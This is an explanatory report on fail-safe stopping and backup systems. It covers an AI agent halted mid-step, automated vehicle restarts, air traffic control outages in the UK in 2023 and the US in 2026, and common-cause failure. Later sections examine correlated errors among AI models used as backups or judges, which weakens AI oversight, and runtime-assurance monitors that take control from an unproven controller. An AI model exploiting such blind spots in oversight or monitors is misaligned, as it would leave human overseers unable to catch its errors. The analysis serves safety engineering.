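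The third case is an AI agent that changes equipment in a plant. Suppose it is switching a cooling circuit from one pump to another. It has shut down the old pump and is about to start the new one when an overseer presses stop. The agent halts immediately, leaving the circuit without cooling. Finishing would have taken 20 seconds, but a technician may need 20 minutes to work out what state the valves are in. The same problem arises on a computer network if a security change is stopped after reaching 40 of 100 routers, which leaves a mix of configurations that nobody has tested.

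The agent should finish the step, according to the risk-times-duration comparison. But the overseer may have pressed stop because the agent was misbehaving, in which case its next step cannot be trusted. The solution is to order the work so that every intermediate state is safe, for instance by starting the new pump before shutting down the old one. Where that is impossible, a separate, simpler procedure should complete or reverse the step without the agent. A stop button that freezes the agent mid-step does not meet the AI Act's requirement to halt "in a safe state", even if it works instantly.

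### Leaving a safe state

Kröger and Brettin find that regulations and standards deal mostly with how a vehicle comes to a safe stop (the minimal risk condition) and much less with how it drives on afterwards. Under the EU's type-approval rules, a fully automated vehicle may leave only after its own checks, an operator, or both have confirmed that the cause of the stop is gone. ISO 23793-1 always requires some human interaction before the vehicle resumes, so a manufacturer that relies on a self-check alone could meet the EU rule but not the standard.

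German law is more specific and requires the technical supervisor to investigate what triggered the stop and whether it was necessary, and to record the result, before ending the stop. After a defect, a person has to drive the vehicle manually until the fault has been permanently fixed. If the vehicle endangers traffic, it must be removed first and investigated afterwards using the stored driving data. The vehicle's keeper may also act as technical supervisor if suitably qualified, so the person who authorises the restart may also lose money while the vehicle stands idle.

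The operator can leave the vehicle where it is, return it to traffic, or let it "limp" to a better place. Kröger and Brettin treat a stop in a motorway lane as urgent, whereas a stop on the shoulder usually leaves more time. Even a fully repaired car may be safer on the shoulder for a while, because rejoining fast traffic is also risky. Limping can go wrong if the connection drops partway, or if the car moves off when other drivers expect it to stay put. Sometimes staying and moving are both unacceptably risky, and the operator has to choose between them.

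The operator's inspection is limited because it relies mainly on the sensors of the vehicle that has just failed. A damaged camera may have caused the stop and may also fail to show a cyclist beside the car. Kröger and Brettin accept that the operator may need other sources, such as technical services, and expect roadside help to remain indispensable while these vehicles are being introduced.

To see how such decisions might unfold, they drew "scenario trees" for five of their triggers, using yes/no questions such as whether backup power is available. At most eight experts took part in the two sessions, and the trees assign no probabilities, so the trees can show where rules are missing but not how often each outcome would occur. Many branches end with the car temporarily back on the road, sometimes with part of its driving system still defective. The rules barely cover driving with such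 a defect, although the operator may be responsible for what happens next.

Kröger and Brettin suggest giving vehicles better self-checks and more redundant equipment so they can eventually plan their own departure. They also suggest keeping a car off roads where its emergency stop would leave it in an unacceptable position, even if it can otherwise drive there. The second proposal is more useful in the near term because it doesn't depend on a damaged car diagnosing itself correctly.

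## Minimal backup systems in air traffic control

Many organisations keep a minimal backup for when their control system becomes unusable. This is a separate, simpler system with just enough functions to bring flights already under way to a safe end. It generally cannot handle normal traffic, so air traffic services combine it with flow restrictions, which limit how many aircraft may enter an airspace in a given time.

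### Seeing, talking and keeping apart

To land everyone, controllers have to know where each aircraft is, reach its pilot, and keep it away from the others.

| Function | Normal means | Minimal means | What controllers lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing aircraft | Radar picture with each flight's details beside its symbol | Fewer radar feeds, or positions that pilots report by radio | Precision and ready-made labels |
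| Talking to pilots | Voice radio on the sector's main frequency | Backup and emergency frequencies, text messages, satellite links | Speed |
| Keeping aircraft apart | Judgement, helped by alerts and predicted paths | Judgement and wider spacing | Early warning and capacity |

A control tower with no radio can fall back on coloured lights to signal pilots, who acknowledge by rocking their wings (Chokshi, *Pilots and controllers kept communicating during ground stop of US flights*).

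A minimal backup drops automatic flight data, path prediction and optimisation. Flights take longer and burn more fuel without optimisation, and controllers have less time to deal with a conflict when they lose path prediction. Automatic flight data is the hardest of the three to give up, because controllers use it to identify aircraft. When a pilot calls and the screen shows no data for the flight, the controller has to enter its details while keeping other aircraft separated. A backup therefore needs some way to supply flight data, even if it is slow.

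A backup system can drop all of the AI tools that Gaube and colleagues describe. Controllers should still be able to see, talk to and separate aircraft without them, unless the fault that disabled the tools also damaged the radar or radio.

### Working with less

Controllers with fewer aids can safely handle fewer aircraft, so the air traffic service has to let fewer into the airspace. The easiest flights to hold back are those still at the gate, where waiting costs money but adds no risk in the air.

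Wider spacing also cuts capacity. If aircraft flying at 480 knots follow one another five nautical miles apart, 96 can pass a given point in an hour, but at ten miles apart only 48 can. Departures have to be reduced when spacing widens, or the surplus aircraft will end up circling.

Splitting a busy sector takes a second controller, another workstation and a working radio frequency. It also creates a boundary where controllers must hand over flights, which is slow if they have to pass on the details by hand. NATS, Britain's main air traffic service, had a related problem on 14 June 2023, when a local network failed and staff had to coordinate manually with external centres. Flights were delayed by a total of 12,395 minutes.

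Supervisors normally use forecasts of how busy each sector will be to decide when to split or merge sectors. Those forecasts depend on flight data, so they become less reliable during a failure. Supervisors then have to rely more on what they see in the room and what controllers tell them, and leave a margin for what they miss. During a failure in August 2023, NATS supervisors considered separate limits for many small areas but judged them extremely difficult to apply and monitor, so they limited traffic across the whole UK instead. This was easier to supervise but probably delayed some flights that would have caused no difficulty.

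When a centre can provide no service at all, a condition the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls ATC Zero, neighbouring centres have to take over its airspace or route traffic around it. To take it over, they need radio and radar coverage there and controllers who know the sectors, and they can't arrange these in the minutes after a failure. Even a second centre in the same organisation may be unable to help. In August 2023 NATS had data terminals at both its centres, Swanwick in Hampshire and Prestwick in Ayrshire, but nobody had trained the Prestwick staff to enter full flight plans.

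### The flight plan that stopped two processors

The failure on 28 August 2023, a bank holiday Monday and one of the busiest days of the year, is one of the best-documented tests of a minimal backup. An independent panel investigated it for the UK's Civil Aviation Authority and published its findings in the *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024).

The system that failed was a flight plan processor. It received plans from Eurocontrol, the body that coordinates European air traffic, extracted the part of each route inside UK airspace, and passed it to the computer that supplies data to controllers' screens. At 08:32 it received a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris Orly. Eurocontrol had added waypoints (the named positions that define a route) to the airline's original plan.

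The processor found the point where the flight would enter UK airspace, then looked for the exit point. It would accept only a waypoint that was also in the original plan, so it rejected the first two candidates. The third was Deauville in France, which has the code DVL. The original plan contained DVL, but there it referred to Devil's Lake in North Dakota, which the aircraft would pass long before it reached Britain.

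The flight therefore appeared to leave UK airspace before entering it. The processor raised a critical error, disconnected itself so that no corrupt data could reach controllers, and went into maintenance mode. A second processor took over, received the same plan and stopped the same way, because it ran the same software. This took about 20 seconds.

NATS still considers stopping the safest response, because the software could not determine whether one flight plan or many were faulty. The processor was fail-safe, but the service needed a processor that could set aside a single plan and continue with the rest.

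NATS tested the original 2018 version of the software in June 2024 and found that it would have sent the plan to staff for manual processing and kept running. The supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, had rewritten the software in 2021 without the check that made it do this. NATS had not known that the check existed.

Engineers struggled to find the cause because the processor kept receiving the same flight plan. A message switch held the plan at the front of a queue and resent it whenever the processor reconnected, which stopped the processor each time. Staff had created another queue to hold back new messages and believed that no messages were reaching the processor. They therefore ruled out a single bad plan and looked for a more complicated fault.

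The engineer with specialist knowledge of the system was on call at home and first tried to help remotely, then drove in to restart the hardware, arriving at 11:47. NATS didn't contact the supplier until 12:39, and 19 minutes later it had instructions for isolating the faulty message. Automatic processing resumed at 14:27. If NATS had called at 09:30 and the same steps had taken as long, the processor would have been running again by about 11:20. This estimate is optimistic because the engineers' earlier work helped the supplier rule out other causes.

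### Four hours of data, two hours of use

While the engineers searched, other staff entered flight plans by hand. Swanwick had seven terminals for this, which staff normally used to correct the few plans the software rejected. Using all seven, staff could enter about 60 plans an hour, whereas the processor handled 700 to 800 in a typical busy hour and about 900 at peak times.

At first this made little difference to controllers, because the computer that supplies their screens always holds the next four hours of flight data. But the processor was no longer adding new flights, so the data would run out by 12:32. The data was also going out of date as flights changed their routes, speeds, altitudes and departure times. NATS estimates that after about two hours there are too many changes for staff to enter in time, so it would have to restrict traffic even if the computer held more than four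 hours of data.

The store could therefore support normal traffic for about two hours. Not everyone at NATS knew this, and some expected restrictions only towards the end of the four hours. The operations supervisors first heard of the failure 51 minutes after it began. They met at 10:00 to choose the limits, and at 10:43 NATS called Eurocontrol, which issues the restrictions.

| Time | Flights allowed per hour, Swanwick + Prestwick | What had happened |
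|---|---|---|
| 11:00 | 300 + 60 = 360 | The store was 2 hours 28 minutes old |
| 12:30 | 40 + 20 = 60 | The store was about to run out |
| 13:00 | 20 + 10 = 30 | The supplier had isolated the faulty plan, but nobody had tested the repair |
| 15:24 | Limits begin to rise | Automatic processing had been running for almost an hour |
| 16:10 | Strictest limits end | NATS moved to more local restrictions |
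| 18:03 | No limits | Normal air traffic service resumed |

The first limit could be six times the manual entry rate because the store still held usable data for most flights. Traffic stayed above the official limits throughout. NATS staff looked for aircraft that were ready to leave and that controllers could handle, and exempted 365 flights while the UK-wide restrictions were in force.

NATS checked radar data, safety reports and automatic alerts, and found no safety events caused by the failure. About three quarters of the day's planned flights operated. The backup kept aircraft safe, but the disruption affected more than 700,000 people.

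Recovery took much longer than the repair. Airlines had cancelled flights without knowing when the limits would end, and could not simply reinstate them. At 20:30, NATS expected four arrivals an hour at Gatwick instead of the usual 20 or so, although there was room for more. Bristol Airport was still dealing with displaced crews and aircraft a week later.

### Why manual capacity goes to aircraft already flying

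Flow restrictions assign departure times, so they cannot hold back an aircraft that has already taken off. The UK restrictions also applied only to departures from Europe and neighbouring regions. A flight at a gate in Manchester could therefore be held, but one from New York would still arrive even if nobody had entered its details.

There was little spare capacity. NATS put the first limit, 360 flights an hour, at about 75% of expected demand, which implies demand of about 480 flights an hour, or roughly 1,900 in a four-hour store. If one flight in ten needs a correction each hour, staff have 190 corrections to make. They can make only 60 an hour if each takes as long as entering a full plan. If each takes a third as long, they can make 180 and almost keep up, but they have no time to enter new flights, so the store falls behind by another 480 flights every hour.

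Once the store is empty, every flight needs a full entry:

departures to allow per hour = plans staff can enter per hour − entries needed for aircraft that cannot be held back

If staff can enter 60 plans an hour and 30 of them are for aircraft that are coming anyway, that leaves capacity for 30 departures. The final UK limit was also 30, although NATS set it by judging data entry rates and controllers' workload, not by using this formula.

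Entries for incoming aircraft were also the most urgent. If staff missed one, a controller might have to deal with an unidentified aircraft, whereas missing a plan for a parked aircraft made its passengers wait longer. Neighbouring air traffic services send a message about each incoming aircraft, normally 30 to 40 minutes before it enters UK airspace. According to NATS, an increase in these messages was the main reason manual work grew during the day.

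### Whether to pay for a larger backup

The panel asked NATS why it did not have more capacity for manual entry. NATS replied that reaching 80% of the processor's capacity would take about 200 extra staff, on a round-the-clock roster for the busiest seven months, at a cost of £10.75 million a year. It also argued that this much manual entry would cause more errors and create an unacceptable safety risk. Disruption makes the task harder, because airlines file more changes as they look for other routes and departure times.

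The panel estimated that the failure cost airlines about £65 million and that the total cost was probably between £75 million and £100 million, enough to pay for the extra staff for seven to nine years. The processor had been in service for almost five years when it failed, so the cost of the extra staff is closer to the cost of the failure than the headcount suggests.

Even so, the extra staff would have prevented only part of the loss, since entering 80% of the usual number of plans would still have required some restrictions. The failure may also be much rarer than once in nine years, because the processor had handled more than 15 million plans before the one that made it fail. However, airlines and passengers bore most of the cost, so NATS had less to gain from a larger backup than they did.

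The safety objection is more persuasive. If one manually entered plan in 200 contained a serious mistake, staff entering 60 plans an hour would make one about every three hours. At 640 an hour, 80% of a busy hour's traffic, they would make about three an hour, and many of them would have had little practice on live traffic. The panel accepted that a near-complete manual replacement was not justified on safety or cost grounds, but wanted NATS to explore smaller improvements.

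Spending might do more good if it went toward shortening the failure. NATS estimated that keeping specialist engineers on site at all times would take 102 more staff and cost £11.5 million to £16.9 million a year. The panel doubted that this was justified all year but saw a case for it in summer and at other busy times. Software that could set aside one bad flight plan would probably have prevented this failure without extra staff, but it would not help after a power failure or another kind of fault. The manual backup is useful in all of these cases, despite its low capacity.

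### The US ground stop of 13 November 2026

In the UK failure, controllers kept their radar and radio. The failure in the United States on 13 November 2026 disrupted both, so it required a much faster response.

At about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, the FAA's telecommunications network began receiving about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. Older equipment became unstable, and controllers had intermittent trouble with radio and radar. The instability affected 17 of the 22 centres that manage high-altitude traffic and several facilities that guide aircraft near airports, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*. With so many centres affected, the usual plan of handing airspace to a neighbouring centre would have been of limited use.

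The Ritz Herald (2026) reported that the FAA ordered a ground stop, which bars aircraft from taking off, at about 3:54 p.m. The FAA lifted the order at 8:15 p.m. NATS had taken almost two and a half hours to impose its first restriction. It could wait that long because it had stored flight data to work from, but future radar positions and radio calls can't be stored in advance.

The FAA stopped departures even though some radar feeds and radio frequencies worked throughout, because it could not identify the root cause, according to The Korea Times' *US aviation shutdown blamed on L3 Harris installed router* (2026). When the cause of intermittent faults is unknown, a sector with a working radar feed might lose it ten minutes later, after more aircraft have entered. Stopping departures reduces the number of aircraft in the air while engineers investigate.

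Official statements left some confusion about what the FAA had shut down. On the first evening, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told reporters "we shut the system down", as quoted in Common Dreams' *'Duffy Lied'* (2026). The next day he said "we shut down the airspace", according to Bohrer and D'Innocenzio's *Why a problem on the ground can affect flights thousands of miles*. The second version fits the evidence better because officials said the centres did not go dark, although The Ritz Herald wrote that controllers shut down the affected systems as a precaution.

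Engineers deliberately disconnected parts of the network. L3Harris, the contractor that runs it, blocked traffic from a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, and a radar site in Amarillo, Texas. The FAA disabled a broadcasting function on the routers where the flood began and on about 60 similar ones, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*. These measures stabilised the network.

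About 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the ground-stop order came. Business Standard's *US aviation shutdown explained* reported that they continued to their destinations or landed at alternative airports where necessary, and that critical medical, police and military flights carried on. In *The role of a pilot during a ground stop*, by Bartlam, Jarenwattananon and Detrow, former airline pilot John Cox said crews could try backup frequencies, contact other pilots, or use a text-based data link. He also said that aircraft were landing but very few were leaving, and that Chicago O'Hare and Washington's Reagan National had said they were short of ground space. A plan to land all aircraft therefore has to include space to park them.

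The stop and its aftermath led to more than 18,000 cancelled flights and disrupted travel for over 1.5 million passengers, according to Hindustan Times' *US could face more serious aviation outages without immediate action, official says* (2026). A slower flow of departures might have reduced these numbers, but an outage in Dallas in September 2025 suggests the gain could have been small. Communications failures there disrupted the facility that guides aircraft around the city's two main airports. The FAA found other ways to release flights from their gates, but an American Airlines executive called the process extremely slow, and his airline cancelled more than 530 flights that day (CBS News, *Outdated infrastructure is to blame for hours long ground stop*).

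### What investigators have found so far

By early December, the FAA, the Transportation Secretary and L3Harris agreed that a router problem had flooded the network, but they gave different explanations for it.

FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford told a House subcommittee on 1 December that a technician had tried and failed to install a router in El Dorado on 21 October. The technician returned on 13 November, unaware that a fault in the main fibre-optic line was preventing the router from configuring itself properly. According to Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026), Bedford said the technician forced the change through, which set off a flood of signals on a backup copper line. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* says this account comes from a preliminary analysis that the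 FAA is still evaluating.

Duffy told a Senate subcommittee the next day that the router was misconfigured and had created a "loop of data". KSL's *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed to prevent air traffic control* reported that he said technicians at the site were not adequately equipped to monitor for problems. MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop* reported that he also said the router itself was sound. L3Harris instead blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, which a recent change from copper to fibre had made worse, and asked the manufacturer for a software modification.

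These explanations can all be partly true, since a hidden incompatibility could make a forced installation much more damaging. But incompatibility alone is unlikely to fully explain what happened. Senator Maria Cantwell pointed out that 68 earlier installations had caused no such trouble, according to AVweb's *Duffy Grilled Over Nationwide Ground Stop*. Duffy has asked his department's inspector general to examine L3Harris's management of the network and the FAA's oversight of the company. He said L3Harris had not handed over its logs, while L3Harris said FAA officials had been reviewing them at its headquarters since 14 November.

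The FAA was also introducing Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART), an $875 million AI planning tool meant to reduce delays and fuel use. Earlier that week, the FAA had said it would now use SMART in the airspace of all 22 centres. After the stop, Duffy said the tool was "not even plugged in", as Common Dreams reported. The two statements seem to conflict unless the FAA announced the rollout before installing the tool. SMART's maker, Air Space Intelligence, said that neither the tool nor its integration with FAA systems had caused the stop, according to Texas Public Radio's *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos* (2026).

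Nothing in the later findings points to SMART. A journalist who spoke to 60 controllers on the first night said none of them believed Duffy's explanation, partly because this kind of work normally happens at night. The FAA has since said that work at remote sites has typically happened during the day, which answers that objection.

A minimal backup can drop a planning tool like SMART, but losing the tool could still be dangerous if traffic has risen beyond what controllers can handle without it. Suppose controllers can safely handle 15 aircraft in a sector on their own and 18 with an AI tool. If the tool stops while the sector is full, controllers have three aircraft too many, and flow restrictions cannot remove aircraft already in the sector. The air traffic service would have to keep the sector closer to 15 aircraft or have a second controller ready to split it. NATS faced a much larger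 gap between automatic and manual capacity in 2023, but its stored data gave it about two hours to reduce traffic. This suggests that controllers would have far less time if they lost a tool that plans only 20 to 30 minutes ahead.

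## Whether the backup fails together with the main system

A minimal backup is useful only if it still works after the main system stops. In a common-cause failure, one cause disables both. This happened in the UK in 2023, when a single flight plan stopped both a processor and its backup.

That backup gave NATS redundancy, a second copy of the same system. A second copy protects against faults that affect one machine at a time, such as a worn-out power supply, but it has the same design mistakes as the first. Diversity means building the backup differently, so that whatever makes the main system fail is less likely to make the backup fail too. Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov, in *Mitigating potential deviations*, recommend diverse redundancy for automated vehicles and point to the North American blackout of 2003, when backup systems failed in the same way as the primary ones.

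### The arithmetic of joint failure

Suppose the main system and its backup each fail once in 1,000 demands, a demand being an occasion when the equipment has to work. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. Now suppose that a tenth of each unit's failures come from causes that disable both units:

chance that both fail = shared failures + coincidences = (0.1 × 0.001) + (0.9 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.0001

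That is about one in 10,000, a hundred times as often as independence would suggest. Nearly all of it comes from the shared failures.

| Units | Share of failures in common | All units fail about once in |
|---|---|---|
| One | | 1,000 demands |
| Two | None | 1,000,000 |
| Two | 1% | 91,000 |
| Two | 10% | 10,000 |
| Three | 10% | 10,000 |
| Two | 50% | 2,000 |

A third unit with the same weakness adds almost no protection. Cutting the fraction of failures that have a shared cause from 10% to 1% makes joint failure about nine times rarer, so an organisation with money for one improvement should usually spend it on reducing this fraction. But hardly anyone knows the fraction in advance. An operator would need to observe millions of demands on the system to confirm a joint failure rate of one in a million, so a figure that low generally rests on an assumption that the units fail independently.

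### How US centres gave up a dissimilar backup

Twenty of the US centres that manage high-altitude air traffic use a computer system called En Route Automation Modernization (ERAM), which was fully in use by March 2015. According to the FAA's *En Route Automation Modernization (ERAM)*, ERAM's two functionally identical channels "eliminate a single point of failure". The centres also kept an older, separate system, Enhanced Backup Surveillance (EBUS), which could still show controllers where aircraft were if ERAM failed.

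There is a good case for identical channels. Controllers have every function they are used to on either channel, so they can switch without cutting traffic or practising a second way of working. Engineers also maintain only one program. ERAM failed seven times between 2014 and late 2018, or roughly once per centre every ten to fourteen years.

A second channel offers little protection from a mistake in the software that both channels run. On 30 April 2014, a U-2 spy plane crossed Southern California at 60,000 feet. FlightGlobal reported that ERAM, the FAA's air traffic control system, recorded the plane at 10,000 feet and failed while calculating how to keep it clear of lower traffic. The failure led to a ground stop at Los Angeles. In August 2015, the Washington centre lost ERAM for several hours because of a new function that let controllers build a window of frequently used data. AINonline's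 *Eram Software Function Caused Automation Lapse, FAA Says* (2015) reports that when controllers changed their settings, the old ones stayed in memory until it was full. Controllers fell back on backup systems and procedures, but the disruption affected thousands of flights over several days.

On New Year's Eve 2015, controllers at the Denver centre worked on EBUS for more than 20 minutes while technicians restored ERAM, and the centre never had to declare ATC Zero. PASS (2016), the union for FAA technicians, reported that display processors had trouble in two areas of the centre and on both ERAM channels, even though the channels used different models of processor at each controller's position. The most likely explanation is a shared software fault, but the union did not give a cause. It concluded that ERAM needed more backup, and was already discussing one for what it called ERAM's "single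 point(s) of failure". The FAA says ERAM has no single point of failure.

The FAA nevertheless decided to retire EBUS because it was incompatible with planned upgrades to ERAM. As of November 2018, the agency had not determined whether the two channels would be enough without EBUS, and it had not introduced the annual tests of ERAM's contingency plan that federal guidelines called for. Removal began at the first three sites to receive the upgrade, Fort Worth, Minneapolis and Cleveland. The plan was for technicians and controllers to discuss the risks, then to disable the EBUS interface about 30 days before the second phase of the work, and finally to remove the equipment from the consoles. PASS (2019) reported that all three sites had finished by 31 December 2019.

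Incompatibility with the main system is a good reason to replace an old backup, but a weak reason to go without any dissimilar backup. Keeping EBUS would, however, have required the FAA to adapt it to every change in ERAM and keep controllers practised on it, and a neglected backup can create false confidence. The union's 2016 update mentioned a planned substitute, Simple Flight Data Management. Its usefulness would depend on how much software and equipment it shares with ERAM.

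### Backups that failed when needed

A backup can also be broken long before anyone needs it. In 2024 the FAA moved the controllers who guide aircraft into Newark airport from New York to Philadelphia, but kept sending them radar data from New York. On 28 April 2025 the main data line failed. An FAA official told a Senate panel that the second line "did not kick in like it was designed to do" (Bloomberg Law, *Newark Backup Data Line Failed Before 90-Second Radar Outage*, 2025). Controllers could neither see nor talk to the aircraft for 90 seconds, long enough for an airliner approaching at 240 knots to cover six nautical miles.

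A similar brief outage followed on Friday 9 May. The FAA installed a software update that night, and when the main line failed again on Sunday, the backup took over and the radar stayed on. Controllers still had so little confidence in the backup that the FAA stopped Newark traffic for about 45 minutes as a precaution, according to WHYY's *Software update keeps Newark airport radar online* (2025). One successful switch after two failures is some evidence that the repair will keep working, but not much.

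The outages kept reducing capacity after the repair. Several controllers had taken 45-day trauma leave after the first one, which worsened an existing shortage. On the Monday after the successful switch, flights were still more than an hour and a half late on average. The FAA had laid new fibre-optic lines by then and planned to test them for two weeks before relying on them. Transportation Secretary Duffy said hardware problems the previous October and November should have served as a warning.

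In the Dallas outage of September 2025, cut fibre-optic cables disabled both the primary and the secondary data paths. The FAA said its contractor L3Harris had failed to ensure that the redundancies worked, CBS News reported. The ground stop lasted about five hours, and another outage caused a shorter stop the next morning after overnight repairs only partly succeeded. The FAA also blamed outdated infrastructure. New cables might break less often, but the agency would still need to check that the two paths are separate and that traffic switches to the other path when one fails.

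A backup is more likely to work when needed if it is tested often. Suppose a standby line develops a hidden fault about once every ten years, and nobody notices until the next test. On average, the fault goes unnoticed for half the interval between tests. The line is then out of order about 5% of the time with yearly tests and about 0.4% with monthly tests. Both figures are worse than the one in 1,000 in the table above. The test also has to include the switchover, because at Newark the second line existed but did not take over.

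### What diversity costs

Software engineers tried to obtain diversity by having separate teams write the same program. In N-version programming, a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer, so that the other versions can outvote one with a bug. Each version costs roughly as much as the first, and every version needs maintenance. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* that these costs have confined the method to a few specialised fields.

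In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor, using the same specification and without talking to one another. Every version had to pass 200 test cases before being run on a million random ones. The programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and later work traced most of the joint failures to a few kinds of mistake, chiefly in geometry.

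Programs written separately can still fail together, because some inputs are harder than others for every programmer. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each program fails on a tenth of those and on nothing else. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000, but two programs fail together on a tenth of a tenth of the hard 1%, which is one input in 10,000. That is the same rate as if 10% of each program's failures had a common cause. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee gave the general version of this argument, in which independence cannot be taken for granted because every team works from the same imperfect specification.

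Defenders of diversity made two replies. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller argued that teams using different methods might find different inputs hard. In the example above, if no input were hard for both programs, they would never fail together, which is better than failing independently. Les Hatton accepted that failures are correlated but argued that several versions could still be more reliable than one.

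Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the entry test. At least two programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many programs made the same mistake, drawing a circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that encloses them. Changing the language or the agent did not eliminate this mistake.

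Hatton's reply still held up. When Ron and colleagues let every possible trio of programs vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 per program to 131 per trio. That drop overstates the benefit of voting, because one very bad program accounts for more than half of the single-program average. The share with no failures rose more modestly, from 56% of single programs to 68% of trios. The trios that still failed did so on about 416 inputs each, close to the number on which programs failed together. Voting had prevented most of the failures caused by isolated bugs but not those caused by the common one.

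### What AI backups have in common

An organisation might keep a second AI model ready in case its main one fails. The two models may have learned from much of the same public text and code, and one may even derive from the other, or both from the same base model. Developers also tune their models against the same test suites, so they may all miss whatever those suites leave out. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) therefore treats different vendor names as weak evidence of independence, and calls for a new measurement each time a vendor updates a model.

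The main and backup models can also share infrastructure. Models from two different companies may run in the same cloud provider's data centre and go down together. In *The AI Resilience Gap*, Shelby (2026) writes that many services at financial firms depend on a handful of model suppliers, and that the infrastructure beneath those suppliers is even more concentrated. A firm cannot easily tell how many others will switch to the same backup on the same day. Shelby also warns that a supplier may change a model in a way that makes its answers worse while it still passes every availability check. An automatic switch that waits for the main model to stop responding would not be triggered in that case.

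Shared sensors and other inputs are easy to overlook because the main and backup models may be different. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) argues that even dissimilar models fail together if they all read the same corrupted database, telemetry or tool output. If a radar feed places an aircraft five miles from its true position, two route-planning tools that rely on the feed can agree on a dangerous route, and their agreement might make a controller less likely to question it. A backup with its own source of position data would offer better protection than a third model reading the same feed.

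### How often models make the same mistakes

The largest comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), covered more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random picks among the three wrong options. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did accurate models with nothing obvious in common. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection.

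Two models may sometimes choose the same wrong answer only because it is more tempting than the other wrong options. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) allowed for this by using the other models' answers to estimate how tempting each wrong option was. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, pairs of models still failed alike more often than chance would predict. The excess was about half as large among the pairs whose writing had the least structure in common, measured by how poorly the two models' texts compress together. An organisation could use this compression test to shortlist a backup, but the relationship is too weak to certify one.

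More capable models do not seem to solve the problem. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capability rises, even after adjusting for the agreement that high accuracy alone produces. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which of two answers was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. With an error rate of about 8%, a second model would also be wrong in roughly six of every ten cases where the first was. By the paper's measure, the three judges provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges would.

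How closely two models' errors match varies a good deal with the task. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found almost no correlation between the errors of a Claude and a Gemini model over 62 tasks (0.12, where 1 is a perfect match), while a cluster of other leading models averaged 0.90. But *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.74 between the errors of a Claude and a Gemini model in forecasts on 568 questions. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. Two models that look independent on one task may therefore fail together on another, so a buyer has to test them on the task they will do.

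How the main system and its backup handle unusual inputs also matters, because that is when the backup is most likely to be needed. Nogueira and colleagues had twelve models write programs for 224 problems and found that failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size, than on ordinary inputs. Combining programs by vote achieved less than half the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently, and about a quarter when one model wrote them all. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference, so giving one model two sets of instructions is a poor substitute for using two models.

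Voting can be worse than relying on one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting provided no way to identify which one.

Hossain and colleagues found that errors were more independent when they mixed strong models with weaker ones whose weights are public. The errors of a strong and a weak model had a correlation of only 0.07. On general questions, the mixed group's majority was slightly less accurate than that of the three strong models, at 91.5% against 93.3%. On 300 safety comparisons, where the strong models did much worse than on general questions, the mixed group was more accurate, at 71% against 68%. The difference is only ten comparisons, so it is suggestive at best.

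Nearly all of these measurements concern language models answering questions or writing code. Tools that predict aircraft paths work differently, so an air traffic safety case should not rely on a correlation measured on a law exam. The causes of joint failure still apply, because those tools can also share data, suppliers and sensors. For a safety-critical AI system, the most dissimilar backup may be one with no learned model. A simple controller that engineers can check in full shares no training data with the model it replaces, though it will still go wrong if both read the same faulty sensor.

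## Automatic fallback that works without an overseer

A backup controller helps only if it takes over in time, and when no overseer can make the switch, software has to do it. In runtime assurance, a monitor watches a capable but unproven controller and hands control to a simple, trusted one before the system becomes unsafe.

### From factory upgrades to Simplex

The idea comes from the Simplex architecture, developed by Lui Sha and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University by the mid-1990s. They designed it with factories and weapons in mind, because managers there kept outdated software for fear that a faulty upgrade would stop a running system. Running three copies and taking the majority answer did not help. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) point out in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* that if engineers upgrade one copy, the other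 two outvote it, and if they upgrade two, those two outvote the third even when the upgrade has a bug.

Simplex lets a new controller run the plant while trusted software checks that the plant stays within its safety limits. The new controller and the trusted one can give different outputs as long as both meet the same requirements. Sha and colleagues compare this to the oxygen masks on an airliner, which keep passengers alive if the cabin loses pressure but don't work as well as a pressurised cabin. To demonstrate the design, they had a computer balance an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a motor keeps correcting it, and invited the audience to put bugs in the software. The audience's changes could improve the control but not degrade it.

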